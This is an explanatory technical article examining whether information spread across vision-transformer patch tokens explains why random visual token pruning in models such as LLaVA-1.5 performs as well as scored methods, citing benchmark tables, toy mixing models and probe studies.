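# Does image-level information spread across vision transformer patch tokens explain why random token pruning works?

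## Visual tokens, random pruning and the result to be explained

A vision-language model is a neural network that takes an image and some text, usually a question, and replies in text. In most of these models, a vision encoder turns the image into a list of vectors, called tokens, and a large language model processes them along with the words of the question. An image produces hundreds or even thousands of tokens, compared with a few dozen for the text. Most of the computation therefore goes into processing the image, so engineers have looked for image tokens they can delete without making the answers worse. Deleting these tokens is called visual token pruning.

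Researchers have published many rules for deciding which tokens to delete. Several groups compared those rules with keeping a random subset and found that random subsets often do about as well. One proposed explanation is that the vision encoder copies a summary of the image into every token before pruning, so any sizable subset contains that summary. This is plausible because vision encoders do move information between tokens, but there are other explanations that don't involve copying. Judging between them requires knowing where the tokens come from and how well the random subsets performed.

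### One image through LLaVA-1.5-7B

LLaVA-1.5-7B is an open model from 2023 that much of the pruning literature still uses, and its pipeline is simple enough to follow from end to end. The model first resizes the image to 336 × 336 pixels. Its vision encoder is a vision transformer, the image half of CLIP, which OpenAI trained to match pictures with their captions. The encoder divides the image into patches of 14 × 14 pixels, which makes 24 rows of 24, or 576 patches. A linear map turns the pixels of each patch into a vector of 1,024 numbers, and the encoder adds a second vector that marks the patch's position. The resulting vectors are the patch tokens.

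The vision transformer adds one more token, called [CLS] for "class", which doesn't correspond to any patch. CLIP's training compared only the final state of this token with the caption, so it pushed [CLS] to summarise the whole picture but did not directly constrain the final states of the patch tokens.

All 577 tokens then pass through 24 layers. In each layer, self-attention gives each token a weighted sum of the contents of all the others, and then a small network transforms each token separately. Information moves between patches only during self-attention, a transfer called "mixing". LLaVA discards [CLS] and uses the patch tokens from the second-to-last layer, which have been through 23 rounds of mixing.

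A small two-layer network called a projector then converts each vector of 1,024 numbers into one of 4,096, the input width of the language model. It processes each token separately, so it does not mix information between tokens. The resulting 576 visual tokens enter the language model, a 32-layer version of Vicuna-7B, followed by the question. Attention in the language model lets each token draw only on earlier tokens, so the words of the question can use information from every visual token, but the visual tokens receive none from the question.

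*When Token Pruning is Worse than Random* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes this chain of encoder, projector and language model as the common design of current models. The details vary between model families. LLaVA-NeXT, the successor to LLaVA-1.5, produces up to 2,880 visual tokens per image, and the Qwen2-VL models merge each group of four adjacent patches into one token, so each token covers a larger part of the image.

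### Deleting tokens

*EntropyPrune* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) estimates that one layer of the language model takes about 4n²d + 24nd² arithmetic operations, where n is the number of visual tokens and d is the width of the vectors, here 4,096. With 576 tokens, the first term is only about 2 percent of the second, so computation grows almost in proportion to n. Deleting a fraction r of the tokens after layer k of L therefore saves roughly r(L − k)/L of the computation. For example, removing three quarters of them after layer 2 of 32 saves about 70 percent. Running time falls by less, because other parts of the system take time too. *Can Visual Input Be Compressed?* (Peng, Du and colleagues, 2025) reports a test on the model InternVL3-8B in which deleting 89 percent of the visual tokens at random before the language model cut the running time for one benchmark from 761 to 491 seconds.

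A pruning method can delete visual tokens at the language model's input or after one of its early layers. If it deletes them at the input, any information the surviving tokens hold about the rest of the image must have reached them in the vision encoder. If it deletes them after layer 2, information could also have spread inside the language model, where two layers of attention have already let the question's tokens draw on all the visual tokens and later visual tokens draw on earlier ones.

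The best-known method of the second kind is FastV, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2024. FastV ranks each visual token by the attention it receives from the last prompt token in an early layer, averaged over that layer's attention heads. It keeps the top-ranked tokens and removes the rest from all later layers. An importance score is any number that a method uses to rank tokens this way. SparseVLM, another method of this kind, selects the words in the question that seem relevant to the image, scores the visual tokens by the attention from those words, and prunes in several layers instead of one. Random pruning keeps a uniformly random subset of the required size, without scoring the tokens.

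### The comparison on eight benchmarks

*Token Pruning in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Wen, Gao et al., 2025) compares these methods with random pruning on LLaVA-1.5-7B, using eight benchmarks. GQA contains compositional questions about scenes. The English and Chinese versions of MMBench, along with MME, test general perception and reasoning, and POPE tests whether a model can tell if a given object is in the picture. ScienceQA covers school science, TextVQA requires reading words in the image, and VizWiz consists of questions that blind people asked about their own photographs. The last row below shows retention, which is the pruned model's accuracy as a share of the unpruned model's, averaged over the eight benchmarks.

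| Benchmark | All 576 tokens | Random, 144 kept | FastV, 144 kept | SparseVLM, 144 kept | Random, 64 kept | FastV, 64 kept | SparseVLM, 64 kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GQA | 61.9 | 59.0 | 56.5 | 55.1 | 55.9 | 46.1 | 52.7 |
| MMBench | 64.7 | 62.2 | 59.3 | 59.5 | 58.1 | 47.2 | 56.2 |
| MMBench-CN | 58.1 | 54.1 | 42.1 | 51.0 | 48.1 | 38.1 | 46.1 |
| MME | 1862 | 1736 | 1689 | 1711 | 1599 | 1255 | 1505 |
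| POPE | 85.9 | 79.4 | 71.8 | 77.6 | 70.4 | 58.6 | 75.1 |
| ScienceQA | 69.5 | 67.8 | 65.3 | 69.3 | 66.8 | 64.9 | 62.2 |
| TextVQA | 58.2 | 51.7 | 53.6 | 54.9 | 48.2 | 47.8 | 51.8 |
| VizWiz | 50.0 | 51.9 | 51.3 | 51.4 | 51.6 | 50.8 | 50.1 |
| Retention | 100% | 95.0% | 89.8% | 93.5% | 89.1% | 78.2% | 87.3% |

The model keeps 95 percent of its accuracy when three quarters of the visual tokens are removed at random. Random pruning beats FastV on seven of the eight benchmarks at 144 tokens and on all eight at 64, and it beats SparseVLM on six of eight at both sizes. Pooling neighbouring tokens, which is about as crude, does comparably well, keeping 96.4 percent of accuracy at 144 tokens and 87.6 percent at 64.

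Without MMBench-CN, FastV's average deficit to random pruning at 144 tokens shrinks from 5.2 points to about 3. On VizWiz, every pruned version scores slightly above the full model, which raises all the averages. Leaving it out lowers random pruning's retention at 64 tokens from 89 to 87 percent. TextVQA is the only benchmark on which SparseVLM beats random pruning at both sizes, and the only one on which FastV beats it at all. It is also the benchmark where the answer is most likely to be in a few particular patches. The table has no error bars for repeated random draws, and Wen and colleagues do not specify the layer at which they delete the random tokens. Neither omission seems serious enough to overturn an 11-point difference.

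### Other models, and methods that beat random

Peng and colleagues repeated the exercise on newer models and separated the two places of deletion. They also included DivPrune, a 2025 method that ignores attention and picks the subset whose two most similar members are as dissimilar as possible. The figures below are average scores over nine benchmarks for InternVL3-8B and ten for Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

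| Model | Tokens kept | Random, at input | Random, after layer 2 | FastV, after layer 2 | DivPrune, at input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-8B (full: 72.2) | 33.3% | 64.7 | 67.1 | 66.2 | 69.5 |
| | 22.2% | 62.9 | 63.9 | 65.0 | 67.6 |
| | 11.1% | 60.7 | 60.7 | 62.3 | 64.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B (full: 69.3) | 33.3% | 57.5 | 56.6 | 56.5 | 59.8 |
| | 22.2% | 54.7 | 53.7 | 53.0 | 57.7 |
| | 11.1% | 50.1 | 49.2 | 44.0 | 52.9 |

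(The full-model figure for InternVL3-8B is the mean of its nine scores. Peng and colleagues print 70.0, which those scores do not yield.)

FastV and random pruning are within about 1.5 points of each other in five of the six rows, and FastV is 5 points worse in the sixth. Where random pruning happens makes little difference. Compared with pruning at the input, pruning after layer 2 is up to 2.4 points better on InternVL3-8B and about a point worse on Qwen2.5-VL-7B. So whatever makes random subsets sufficient is probably largely present at the input, before the first two layers of the language model process the tokens.

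DivPrune does beat random pruning, by 3 to 5 points on InternVL3-8B and by 2 to 3 on Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The Qwen margin at one third of the tokens is the least reliable, because six of the ten random pruning scores in that setting are identical to another method's, which looks like a copying error.

On LLaVA-1.5-7B, DivPrune leads random pruning by about 1 point with 192 tokens kept and 5 points with 64 across six of the seven test sets in the same benchmark. Peng and colleagues count DivPrune among the six of eight methods that score below random at the two lighter pruning ratios, but that count depends on the seventh test set, MMBench-CN, where DivPrune scores 12.3 with 192 tokens kept and random scores 41.6. Wu and colleagues measured 56.2 for DivPrune on MMBench-CN with the same model and number of tokens, so the low score probably reflects one test set-up and not the method.

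Retention also falls faster on the newer models. Random pruning at the input with 11 percent of tokens kept retains 84 percent of accuracy on InternVL3-8B and 72 percent on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, compared with 89 percent on LLaVA-1.5-7B in Wen and colleagues' test. The comparison is rough because the benchmarks differ. Part of the difference comes from the tasks, since random pruning harms text reading much more than it harms answering questions about science diagrams. On Qwen2.5-VL-7B, scores in this setting fall from 89.0 to 73.0 on ScienceQA and from 78.3 to 31.7 on OCRBench, a test of reading text.

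More recent work has widened the margins somewhat, mostly by considering where in the image the kept tokens lie. *S²Prune* (Jia, Tang and Yang, 2026) reports that when 64 of 576 tokens were kept on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, random pruning was competitive with several published criteria, but a uniform grid did better than random on four of five benchmarks. The paper's method divides the image into cells, with more cells where there is more local detail, and keeps one token per cell. This isolates the effect of token choice from the effect of spread. Choosing at random within each cell retained 80.2 percent of accuracy over three benchmarks, while choosing the token that the language model's first layer changes most retained 85.4 percent. Nearly all of that difference comes from TextVQA, where the score rises from 44.9 to 55.2; on MMBench and ScienceQA the gain is little more than a point.

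Other recent margins are harder to interpret because they are measured against competing methods, not random pruning. Wang and colleagues retain 98.8 percent on LLaVA-1.5-7B with 192 tokens, against 97.0 percent for FastV. *When Text Matters* (Kang, Park and colleagues, 2026) first prunes by attention in the vision encoder and delays text-guided pruning until the middle of the language model. It reports gains in retention of 11 and 17 points over the best earlier methods when deleting 80 and 90 percent of the tokens. An advantage over FastV need not be an advantage over random pruning, as the Wen comparison shows, but gains that large over the best of several baselines would be hard to reconcile with random pruning being close to the best achievable. For questions that span several images, *RI-Prune* (2026) compares methods by how much their kept tokens contribute to predicting the right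 answer. By this measure, FastV and VisionZip, another attention-based method, stay close to random, while the new method keeps clearly more useful tokens.

Baek, Song and colleagues (2026) report in *AgilePruner* that selecting tokens by attention works better on simple images, where the evidence is in a few tokens, while selecting varied tokens works better on crowded images. This is another reason not to expect a single best method. An average over mixed benchmarks can hide both advantages.

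*How Much Can We Prune?* (Cho, Borse and colleagues, 2026) uses brute force to estimate how much better token selection could be on two recent models, Qwen3-VL-4B and Gemma 4 E4B. For each image, a stronger model wrote about 34 questions with answers. The search started with no visual tokens and added one at a time, each time choosing the token that most raised the probability of the correct answers to a random fifth of those questions. This takes half an hour per image on a high-end processor, which is too slow for practical use, but it shows what a subset of a given size can do. With a fifth of the tokens kept, the subsets retained 93.4 percent of accuracy on separate benchmark questions, averaged over three runs, compared with 83.5 percent for the best existing method. Removing the generated questions that overlapped with the benchmark's own lowered the result only to 91.4 percent. Much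 of the accuracy lost in pruning is therefore due to poor selection rather than to the small number of tokens.

Random pruning can match scored pruning late in the language model because the model no longer uses the visual tokens there. Wu and colleagues deleted 90 percent of the visual tokens at different depths of LLaVA-1.5-7B's language model and found that from about layer 16 no method beat random pruning. They estimated the information in a visual token as the probability of the correct answer when only that token remains from a given layer on, minus the probability when no visual token remains. In the early layers this estimate varies a lot between tokens. In a baseball photograph, for example, the informative tokens cluster on the player, and the grass contributes little. By layer 16 the estimate is close to zero for every token on MME, and deleting all the visual tokens at that point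 leaves accuracy almost unchanged. For reading text, the same thing happens later, around layer 24. Parity at these depths is not evidence about the vision encoder. The result to be explained is parity at the input and in the first few layers, where Wu and colleagues find that most methods do keep more informative tokens than random pruning does.

### Parity and retention

The phrase "random pruning works" can refer to retention or to parity. Retention is the ratio A(S)/A(V), where A(S) is the model's accuracy when it receives only a subset S of the visual tokens and A(V) is its accuracy with all of them. Parity means that random subsets of a given size give about the same accuracy, on average, as the subset of that size selected by an importance score. Parity can hold even when both selection methods give low accuracy.

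Each of these two facts can occur without the other. On Qwen2.5-VL-7B with 22 percent of tokens kept, FastV and random pruning after layer 2 are less than a point apart, but both lose more than a fifth of the full model's accuracy. On InternVL3-8B with a third of tokens kept, random pruning at the input still retains 90 percent of the accuracy, but DivPrune retains 96 percent. Random pruning can match a method simply because that method's importance score is bad. There is evidence that FastV's score is bad, since it favours tokens near the end of the sequence whatever they show. But a bad score cannot explain why keeping a random quarter of the tokens retains 95 percent of the accuracy on LLaVA-1.5-7B, because random pruning uses no score.

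The mixing hypothesis offers such a cause, in a weak form and a strong form. The weak form holds that mixing leaves enough image-level information in the tokens (content about the whole picture, such as the type of scene or the main object) for a typical random subset to suffice. This is a claim about the average of A(S) over subsets of a given size. The strong form concerns the worst case and holds that the tokens are interchangeable, so any large enough subset will do, even a badly chosen one.

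Existing results already cast doubt on the strong form. If tokens were interchangeable, FastV's selection would have done as well as a random one, but with 64 tokens it was 11 points worse, and a subset that inverts FastV's ranking does far worse still. Nor could Cho and colleagues' search have found much better subsets. Taken literally, results like "attention scores lose to random" count against the idea that every token holds the whole picture, although they are sometimes cited in support of it. The weak form is consistent with these results because it allows some subsets to be unusually poor and others unusually good.

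There are three other possible explanations. The first is that images are redundant. Neighbouring patches of sky, wall or fur look alike, so a random subset samples every large region without relying on self-attention. The second is that importance scores are poor, which would explain parity but, as just argued, not retention. The third is that many benchmark questions can be answered with little use of the image, so deleting most of it has little effect on accuracy. Random pruning loses most of its accuracy on tasks that require an object's exact position, which gives this explanation some support. These causes can all operate at once, and the practical question is how much each contributes.

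### How often a random subset catches what matters

A short calculation helps to compare the explanations. Suppose that N visual tokens enter the language model, that m of them hold the information a question needs, and that any one of the m is enough. Random pruning keeps k tokens. The number of possible subsets is C(N, k), the number of ways to choose k items from N, and C(N − m, k) of these miss all m useful tokens. The probability that the subset includes at least one of them is therefore

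P = 1 − C(N − m, k) / C(N, k),

which is close to 1 − (1 − k/N)^m when m is small compared with N. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, with N = 576, it gives:

| Useful tokens (m) | 144 kept | 64 kept |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.0% | 11.1% |
| 2 | 43.8% | 21.0% |
| 5 | 76.4% | 44.6% |
| 10 | 94.5% | 69.5% |
| 25 | 99.9% | 95.1% |

Twenty-five tokens cover a five-by-five block of patches, about 4 percent of the picture. Even when only 64 tokens remain, a random subset almost always includes at least one token from an object of that size. If one patch of a dog is enough to recognise a dog, the model can keep most of its accuracy on questions about large objects without any mixing of information across tokens.

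The mixing hypothesis and the redundancy explanation can both be read as claims about m. Under the redundancy explanation, m is large for large objects and small for small ones. Under the mixing hypothesis, m is large for anything the encoder has copied widely, even if it covered few patches in the original image. If information has spread to every token, P is 1. Their predictions therefore differ mainly for small objects and for content that occupies one or two patches.

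The formula overstates the chance that random pruning keeps enough information when a question needs several tokens together. If a word in the image spans three patches and the model needs all three, a random 144 of the 576 tokens include them all only 1.5 percent of the time. By this calculation, scores on reading tasks should collapse under random pruning unless something compensates. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score on OCRBench nearly does, but LLaVA-1.5-7B retains 89 percent of its full TextVQA score with 144 random tokens. Either the encoder has carried some of the text's content into other patches, or the words are large enough to read from fragments, or the model can answer many of the questions without reading the image at all.

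## How self-attention writes image-level information into patch tokens

Self-attention carries information about a word, or anything else in the picture, into the tokens of other patches. How much it carries depends on how strongly it changes a token compared with what the token already holds.

### The update of one patch token

Let h_i be the vector of patch i as it enters a layer. The attention step replaces it with

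h_i′ = h_i + Σ_j a_ij W n(h_j),

where the sum runs over all 577 tokens. The function n is layer normalisation, which brings each vector to a standard scale. The learned matrix W selects the part of a token's content that the layer passes on, and the result, W n(h_j), is the token's value vector. The attention weight a_ij sets how much of token j's value goes into token i. These weights are positive and sum to 1 over j. The formula describes a single attention head. CLIP's large encoder has 16 heads in each layer, each with its own weights and matrix, and adds up their outputs. A small network then adds a term that depends on h_i′ alone.

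The first term, h_i, is the residual (or skip) connection. It carries the token forward unchanged, so the token keeps its information about its own patch unless a later update cancels it. The sum adds information from the rest of the image. Because no attention weight is exactly zero, every token receives something from every other token in every layer.

### A toy model of mixing

Suppose that each layer replaces a share λ of every token with m, the mean of all tokens:

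h_i′ = (1 − λ)h_i + λm.

Subtracting m from both sides gives h_i′ − m = (1 − λ)(h_i − m). The mean stays the same, so each layer multiplies a token's difference from the mean by 1 − λ. The table shows how much of the original difference is left.

| λ | After 6 layers | After 12 layers | After 23 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 89% | 78% | 63% |
| 0.05 | 74% | 54% | 31% |
| 0.1 | 53% | 28% | 9% |
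| 0.2 | 26% | 7% | 0.6% |

In every row, any patch can attend to any other, yet after 23 layers the tokens are mostly distinct in the first row and nearly identical in the last. Full connectivity therefore doesn't determine how much mixing occurs.

The strong form of the mixing hypothesis needs values of λ like those in the bottom rows, where the tokens have become interchangeable, but the weak form could be true even at λ = 0.02. After 23 layers, each token would then be 63 percent its own content and 37 percent the shared mean, which might be enough for a language model to recognise a beach or a kitchen.

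The toy model leaves out two important facts. First, real attention weights are uneven, so a token can take in a lot from a few related patches and very little from the rest of the image. Second, the mean of the tokens in the first layer contains little more than the average colour and texture of the picture. The network needs several layers to compute a useful summary, which leaves fewer than 23 layers to spread it.

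### Why attention weights do not measure transfer

Attention weights are easy to extract from a model, and it is tempting to treat them as amounts of information. But each weight multiplies a value vector, which may be short, or may point in a direction that other values cancel. Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, split the contribution of token j to the attention output o_i into three factors:

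c_ij = a_ij × (‖v_j‖ / ‖o_i‖) × cos(o_i, v_j).

Here v_j is the value vector, ‖·‖ is a vector's length, and the cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way and negative when they oppose each other. To test the formula, they deleted the values that each of four measures ranked highest or lowest in four language models, and recorded how much worse the models then predicted text. Raw attention weights were the worst guide to which tokens mattered, and the full product was the best.

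*Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020) had already reported similar results for BERT, an older language model. It found that BERT gives very large attention weights to punctuation and to the marker that separates sentences, but that the value vectors of these tokens are so short that they add little to the attention output.

The residual connection reduces the effect of attention much further. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2021), in *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*, measured a mixing ratio for BERT, defined as the length of the vector a token receives from other tokens, divided by the sum of that length and the length of the vector it keeps from itself. Judged by attention weights alone, mixing averages 97 percent per layer. It falls to 85 percent after accounting for the lengths of the value vectors, to 22 percent after including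 the residual connection, and to 19 percent after including layer normalisation. The last step doesn't carry over to CLIP, because BERT normalises after adding the residual and CLIP normalises before. But the large drop comes from the residual connection, which both models have.

The toy model assumes that incoming content comes evenly from all tokens, so a mixing ratio of 19 percent is not equivalent to λ = 0.19. The ratio also measures vector length, which can be large even when no information about the image is transferred, as when a token adds the same vector to every patch of every image. This makes some high attention figures hard to interpret. *Objects as Addresses* (2026) studied SigLIP, an encoder that learned from captions as CLIP did but has no [CLS] token, and found a head in which about a third of each patch's attention goes to a single patch. Such a token is an attention sink,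 meaning that it receives far more attention than its local content would justify. It could be spreading a summary of the image or almost no information about it.

### Attention distance, receptive fields and skip connections

Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues made some of the early measurements of mixing in *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?* (2021), using encoders trained to classify images. For each attention head, they computed the attention-weighted average distance in pixels between a patch and the places it attends to. In their larger encoders, the lowest layers had both local heads and heads that covered the whole image, while every head in the highest layers was global. *Rethinking the Use of Vision Transformers for AI-Generated Image Detection* (2025) reports that attention distance also grows with depth in CLIP. Local attention in the lowest layers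 is learned, and it did not develop when Raghu and colleagues trained the same large encoders on the much smaller ImageNet dataset alone.

Like all measures based on attention weights, attention distance ignores the value vectors and the residual connection. The effective receptive field includes both. It measures how much the token at the centre of the image changes when each input pixel changes slightly. In the early layers this token depended mainly on nearby pixels, and around the middle of the network it began to depend on the whole image. Its own patch still stood out clearly, even in late layers, but much less so when Raghu and colleagues measured the output of the attention step before the residual addition. So late attention gathered content from the whole image, while the residual connection kept each token tied to its own location.

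They also divided the length of the vector on the skip connection by the length of the vector each step adds to it. A high ratio means the token passes through almost unchanged. For patch tokens, the ratio was low in the first half of the network and high in the second half. For [CLS], it was the other way round.

This timing limits how much image-level information [CLS] can spread. [CLS] starts as the same learned vector for every image, so at first it contains no information about the picture. In these encoders, it changed little while the patch tokens were changing most, and by the time it was gathering information about the image, each layer was altering the patch tokens only slightly. If CLIP behaves the same way, most of the image-level content in its patch tokens would have come directly from other patches. However, these encoders were classifiers from 2021, and more recent work has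 found a larger role for [CLS] in some encoders.

### From patch to patch

*From independent patches to coordinated attention* (Murphy, 2026) measures how much sharing information between patches improves accuracy in a small 12-layer encoder that classifies an image by averaging its patch tokens. On a 100-class version of ImageNet, the encoder classified 78.2 percent of images correctly with ordinary attention and 69.2 percent with the attention steps removed, so that no patch had any information about the others. Most of the accuracy therefore did not depend on mixing information between patches. Attention did make predictions more consistent across patches. Without it, the patches of one image often predicted more than 50 different classes between them, and with it they predicted far fewer.

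Murphy also trained versions in which every attention head sent its output through a noisy channel, with a penalty on the information transmitted. Sending about one nat (1.4 bits) for every ten patches raised accuracy by one to two points over the encoder without attention, and sending about one nat per patch added roughly two more points. Under the heaviest penalty, only one head stayed active. Its output seemed to indicate whether a patch's pattern recurs elsewhere in the image, and pasting 4, 16 and then 64 copies of a patch into the image shifted the output further each time.

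These results support the weak form of the mixing hypothesis, since they suggest that even a very small amount of information about the rest of the image can be useful. They don't show how much information an ordinary encoder transfers, because the penalty trained these models to transfer less. Averaging the patch tokens also trains every patch token to contribute to a prediction about the whole image, which CLIP's training does not do. Raghu and colleagues found that patch tokens were less tied to their own locations in encoders trained through averaging than in encoders trained through [CLS].

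In *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers*, Shi, Yu and Yang (2026) studied encoders that do use [CLS]. They found the patch token most similar to [CLS] in each image and checked whether it lay inside the box around the main object. In a small vision transformer, it did for 50.1 percent of images. When they trained the encoder with attention restricted to small windows in every layer, the share rose to 59.8 percent, but classification accuracy fell from 72.3 to 63.9 percent. Restricting only four layers had a much smaller effect on both figures. They argue that training rewards the encoder only for labeling the image correctly, and that global attention lets the many background patches take in information about the object.

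The same test gave 39.8 percent for OpenCLIP, an open reproduction of CLIP, and 53.9 percent for a version of OpenCLIP built on a convolutional network, in which each layer combines only neighbouring locations. So the pattern also appears in encoders of the kind LLaVA uses. It is less clear what the pattern implies about copying, because a background patch can resemble [CLS] either because it absorbed the object's meaning or because [CLS] took much of its own content from the background. The window experiment shows that long-range attention contributes to the resemblance, but not in which direction the content moved.

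### Through the [CLS] token

A patch token can also receive image-level information indirectly, through [CLS]. [CLS] gathers content from all the patches, and each patch then attends to [CLS] as it does to any other token, a step known as [CLS] readout. LLaVA-1.5 discards [CLS], so the summary in that token reaches the language model only if the patch tokens have already picked it up.

Ma, Garg and Lucey (2026), in *Vision Transformers Need Separated Local and Global Information Processing*, prove that repeated readout makes patch tokens converge on [CLS] in a simplified encoder. They drop the small network, the normalisation and the matrix W, which leaves

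h_i′ = h_i + a_iC h_C + Σ_j a_ij h_j,

where h_C is the [CLS] vector, a_iC is the attention that patch i gives it, and the sum now covers only patches. They also assume that [CLS] keeps its direction and doubles in length in each layer, as it would if its attention simply returned its own vector.

The proof uses the difference between each patch and [CLS], e_i = h_i − h_C. Since the attention weights sum to 1, the [CLS] terms cancel and e_i′ = e_i + Σ_j a_ij e_j. If every patch gives [CLS] at least a share ε of its attention, each patch's weights on the patches sum to at most 1 − ε, so the largest difference grows by a factor of at most 1 + (1 − ε) = 2 − ε. [CLS] doubles over the same layer, so the largest difference relative to the length of [CLS] is multiplied by at most (2 − ε)/2 = 1 − ε/2 in each layer.

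This is the toy model with [CLS] in place of the mean and λ = ε/2. After 23 layers, at most 63 percent of the initial difference is left if every patch gives [CLS] 4 percent of its attention, and at most 9 percent if every patch gives it 20 percent. *MEROS* (2026) reports that in images with more than 16,000 patches, patches typically gave 3 to 6 percent of their attention to five global tokens combined. That is over a hundred times an even share, but in the formula it would guarantee only slow convergence.

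The omitted parts could change the result considerably. Marouani, Siméoni and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting [CLS] and Patch Token Interaction in Vision Transformers*, compared the two kinds of token at each step inside several trained encoders. The attention step made patches and [CLS] more similar, as the proposition requires, but the normalisation before it had reduced their similarity to about zero or below. Patches therefore don't receive a plain copy of [CLS]. A patch could take in the summary without coming to resemble [CLS], which is another reason not to treat similarity as a measure of transfer. The proposition also predicts that all patches converge, and Ma and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't explain why only some become abnormal in practice.

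Their experiments are therefore stronger evidence than the proof. They studied DINOv2-L, a 24-layer encoder that Meta trained on images without captions, and looked at background patches that end up receiving more attention from [CLS] than any object patch does. The tokens for these patches also have very long vectors. These tokens' attention to [CLS] rose first and peaked at 0.40 near layer 15. Their vectors began to lengthen sharply around layer 17, and the extra attention from [CLS] became prominent around layers 18 to 20.

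Ma and colleagues tested whether readout causes the growth by capping the attention from patches to [CLS] in every layer and redistributing the excess among the other patches. The table gives average vector lengths late in the network. They repeated the test on the larger DINOv2-g and on OpenCLIP.

| Cap on attention to [CLS] | DINOv2-L, affected tokens | DINOv2-L, object patches | DINOv2-g, affected tokens | OpenCLIP, affected tokens | OpenCLIP, object patches |
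|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 523 | 56.7 | 478 | 108.8 | 24.8 |
| 0.3 | 354 | 55.3 | 308 | 105.5 | 24.7 |
| 0.2 | 289 | 54.5 | 229 | 102.0 | 24.6 |
| 0.1 | 173 | 52.8 | 119 | 96.7 | 24.4 |
| 0 | 124 | 51.3 | 53 | 89.2 | 24.1 |
| Change from none to 0 | −76% | −9% | −89% | −18% | −3% |

In the DINOv2 models, readout causes most of the abnormal growth. It isn't the only cause in DINOv2-L, where the affected tokens are still more than twice as long as the others when readout is blocked completely. The length of these tokens doesn't show what they contain. Ordinary patches matter more for random pruning because they make up most of any random subset. Their lengths hardly change, which could mean that they receive little from [CLS] or that they receive content without growing longer.

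The OpenCLIP result suggests the latter. OpenCLIP's design and training are close to those of LLaVA's encoder, and blocking readout shortened its affected tokens by only 18 percent. Yet the same change, with no retraining, made it better at labeling the parts of an image. In this test each patch gets the class name whose text vector is most similar to its own vector. The average overlap between predicted and true regions on the VOC2012 images rose from 33.4 to 40.5 percent. A few abnormal tokens can hardly account for a gain that large, so ordinary CLIP patches probably contain enough content from [CLS] to obscure their own. But the attention withheld from [CLS] went to other patches, so part of the gain may come from extra averaging among similar patches, which can also make a segmentation cleaner.

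The [CLS] route matters more in some encoders than in others. *Growing to See* (2026) trained encoders with the method behind DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2, and found that the layer at which patches attend most to [CLS] shifts with the training schedule. By the final layer, the patches attended little to [CLS]. SigLIP has no [CLS] route, so any mixing must happen between patches, perhaps through the attention sink.

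### Semantic diffusion during long training

The amount of image-level content in patch tokens also depends on how long the encoder trains. *DINOv3* (2025) reports that a 7-billion-parameter encoder kept improving at classifying whole images throughout training, but its accuracy at labelling individual regions peaked after about 200,000 steps and later fell below its early level. Over the same period, the patch tokens grew steadily more similar to [CLS], and patches began to resemble unrelated patches elsewhere in the image.

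The lengths of the patch vectors stayed stable because the encoder had registers, which are extra tokens with no image patch where it can store image-level information. A few abnormally long tokens therefore did not cause the loss of local content. The loss was also reversible. When the DINOv3 team added a training objective that pulls the similarities between patches back towards those in an earlier version of the model, region labelling improved markedly within 10,000 steps.

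Su (2026), in *Vision Transformers Need Better Token Interaction*, uses "semantic diffusion" to mean the spread of image-level information through patch tokens beyond what their location justifies. Su attributes it to a shortcut in training: the objective rewards recognition of the whole image, and ordinary attention connects every pair of tokens, so the encoder can store image-level information in any of them. To test this, Su replaced the function that produces the attention weights with one that sets low weights to exactly zero. Each patch can still attend to any other, but it no longer has to take in some information from all of them. Region labelling on VOC images rose from 42.8 to 48.8 percent, compared with 44.3 percent for registers, and whole-image accuracy didn't fall. These results fit Su's explanation, but the test covered one small encoder without repeated training runs, and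 Su inferred the reduced diffusion from better segmentation and cleaner feature maps.

Semantic diffusion is close to what the mixing hypothesis requires, and it would make longer-trained encoders easier to prune at random. However, neither set of training curves comes from a CLIP encoder. Diffusion might go further in CLIP than in DINOv3, because DINOv3 has an objective that keeps patch tokens local and CLIP does not. Su's measurements also show that diffusion can stop well short of complete copying. Attaching the [CLS] vector to every patch vector consistently improved region labelling, even in the last layers, so the patch tokens of that encoder still lacked some of the usable image-level information in [CLS]. Classifiers trained on single tokens can measure how much of this information a patch token does hold.

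## What a single patch token reveals about the whole image

The most direct way to measure copying is to run the whole image through the encoder, keep one patch token, and try to identify the main object from that token alone. If the token from a patch of lawn is enough to predict "golden retriever", then either mixing has carried information about the dog into that token, or lawns often appear in pictures of dogs. Repeating the test with k random tokens imitates random pruning.

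Researchers usually predict the image's class from a token with a linear probe, a linear classifier trained on the encoder's frozen output. The probe gives each class c the score w_c · h + b_c, where h is the token's vector and w_c and b_c are learned, and picks the class with the highest score. Accuracy for the same token can vary greatly depending on which vectors the classifier was trained on. Some studies train a new probe on single patch tokens. Others reuse the encoder's own classifier, which was trained on [CLS], or a probe trained on the average of all the tokens.

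### Two early results that disagree

Raghu and colleagues fitted a separate probe to each token position in ViT-B/32, an encoder with patches of 32 × 32 pixels, using ten ImageNet photographs per class. They compared a version trained to classify images from the [CLS] token with one trained to classify them from the average of its tokens. Probes on single patch tokens performed poorly in the [CLS] model but well in the averaging model, where a probe on one last-layer token was about as accurate as a probe on all of them pooled. They concluded that the averaging model's late tokens were largely interchangeable, which matches the strong form of the mixing hypothesis.

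A year later, Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues (2022), in *What Do Vision Transformers Learn?*, got a very different result with an encoder trained through [CLS]. They applied ViT-B/16's [CLS] classifier to each patch token from the last layer, without any retraining. The classifier was correct for 75.75 percent of images on average across patches, 80.16 percent at the best patch position, and 84.20 percent when applied to [CLS] itself.

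In *Analyzing Vision Transformers for Image Classification in Class Embedding Space*, Vilas, Schaumlöffel and Roig (2023) repeated the second kind of test on seven encoders, measuring the share of last-layer patch tokens for which the correct class scored highest. The share was 60.7 percent for ViT-B/32, 67.0 percent for ViT-B/16 and 72.6 percent for the larger ViT-L/16, so patch size alone doesn't explain the conflict. The encoder trained through averaging had the lowest share, 52.1 percent, although Raghu and colleagues had found the more informative tokens in that kind of encoder.

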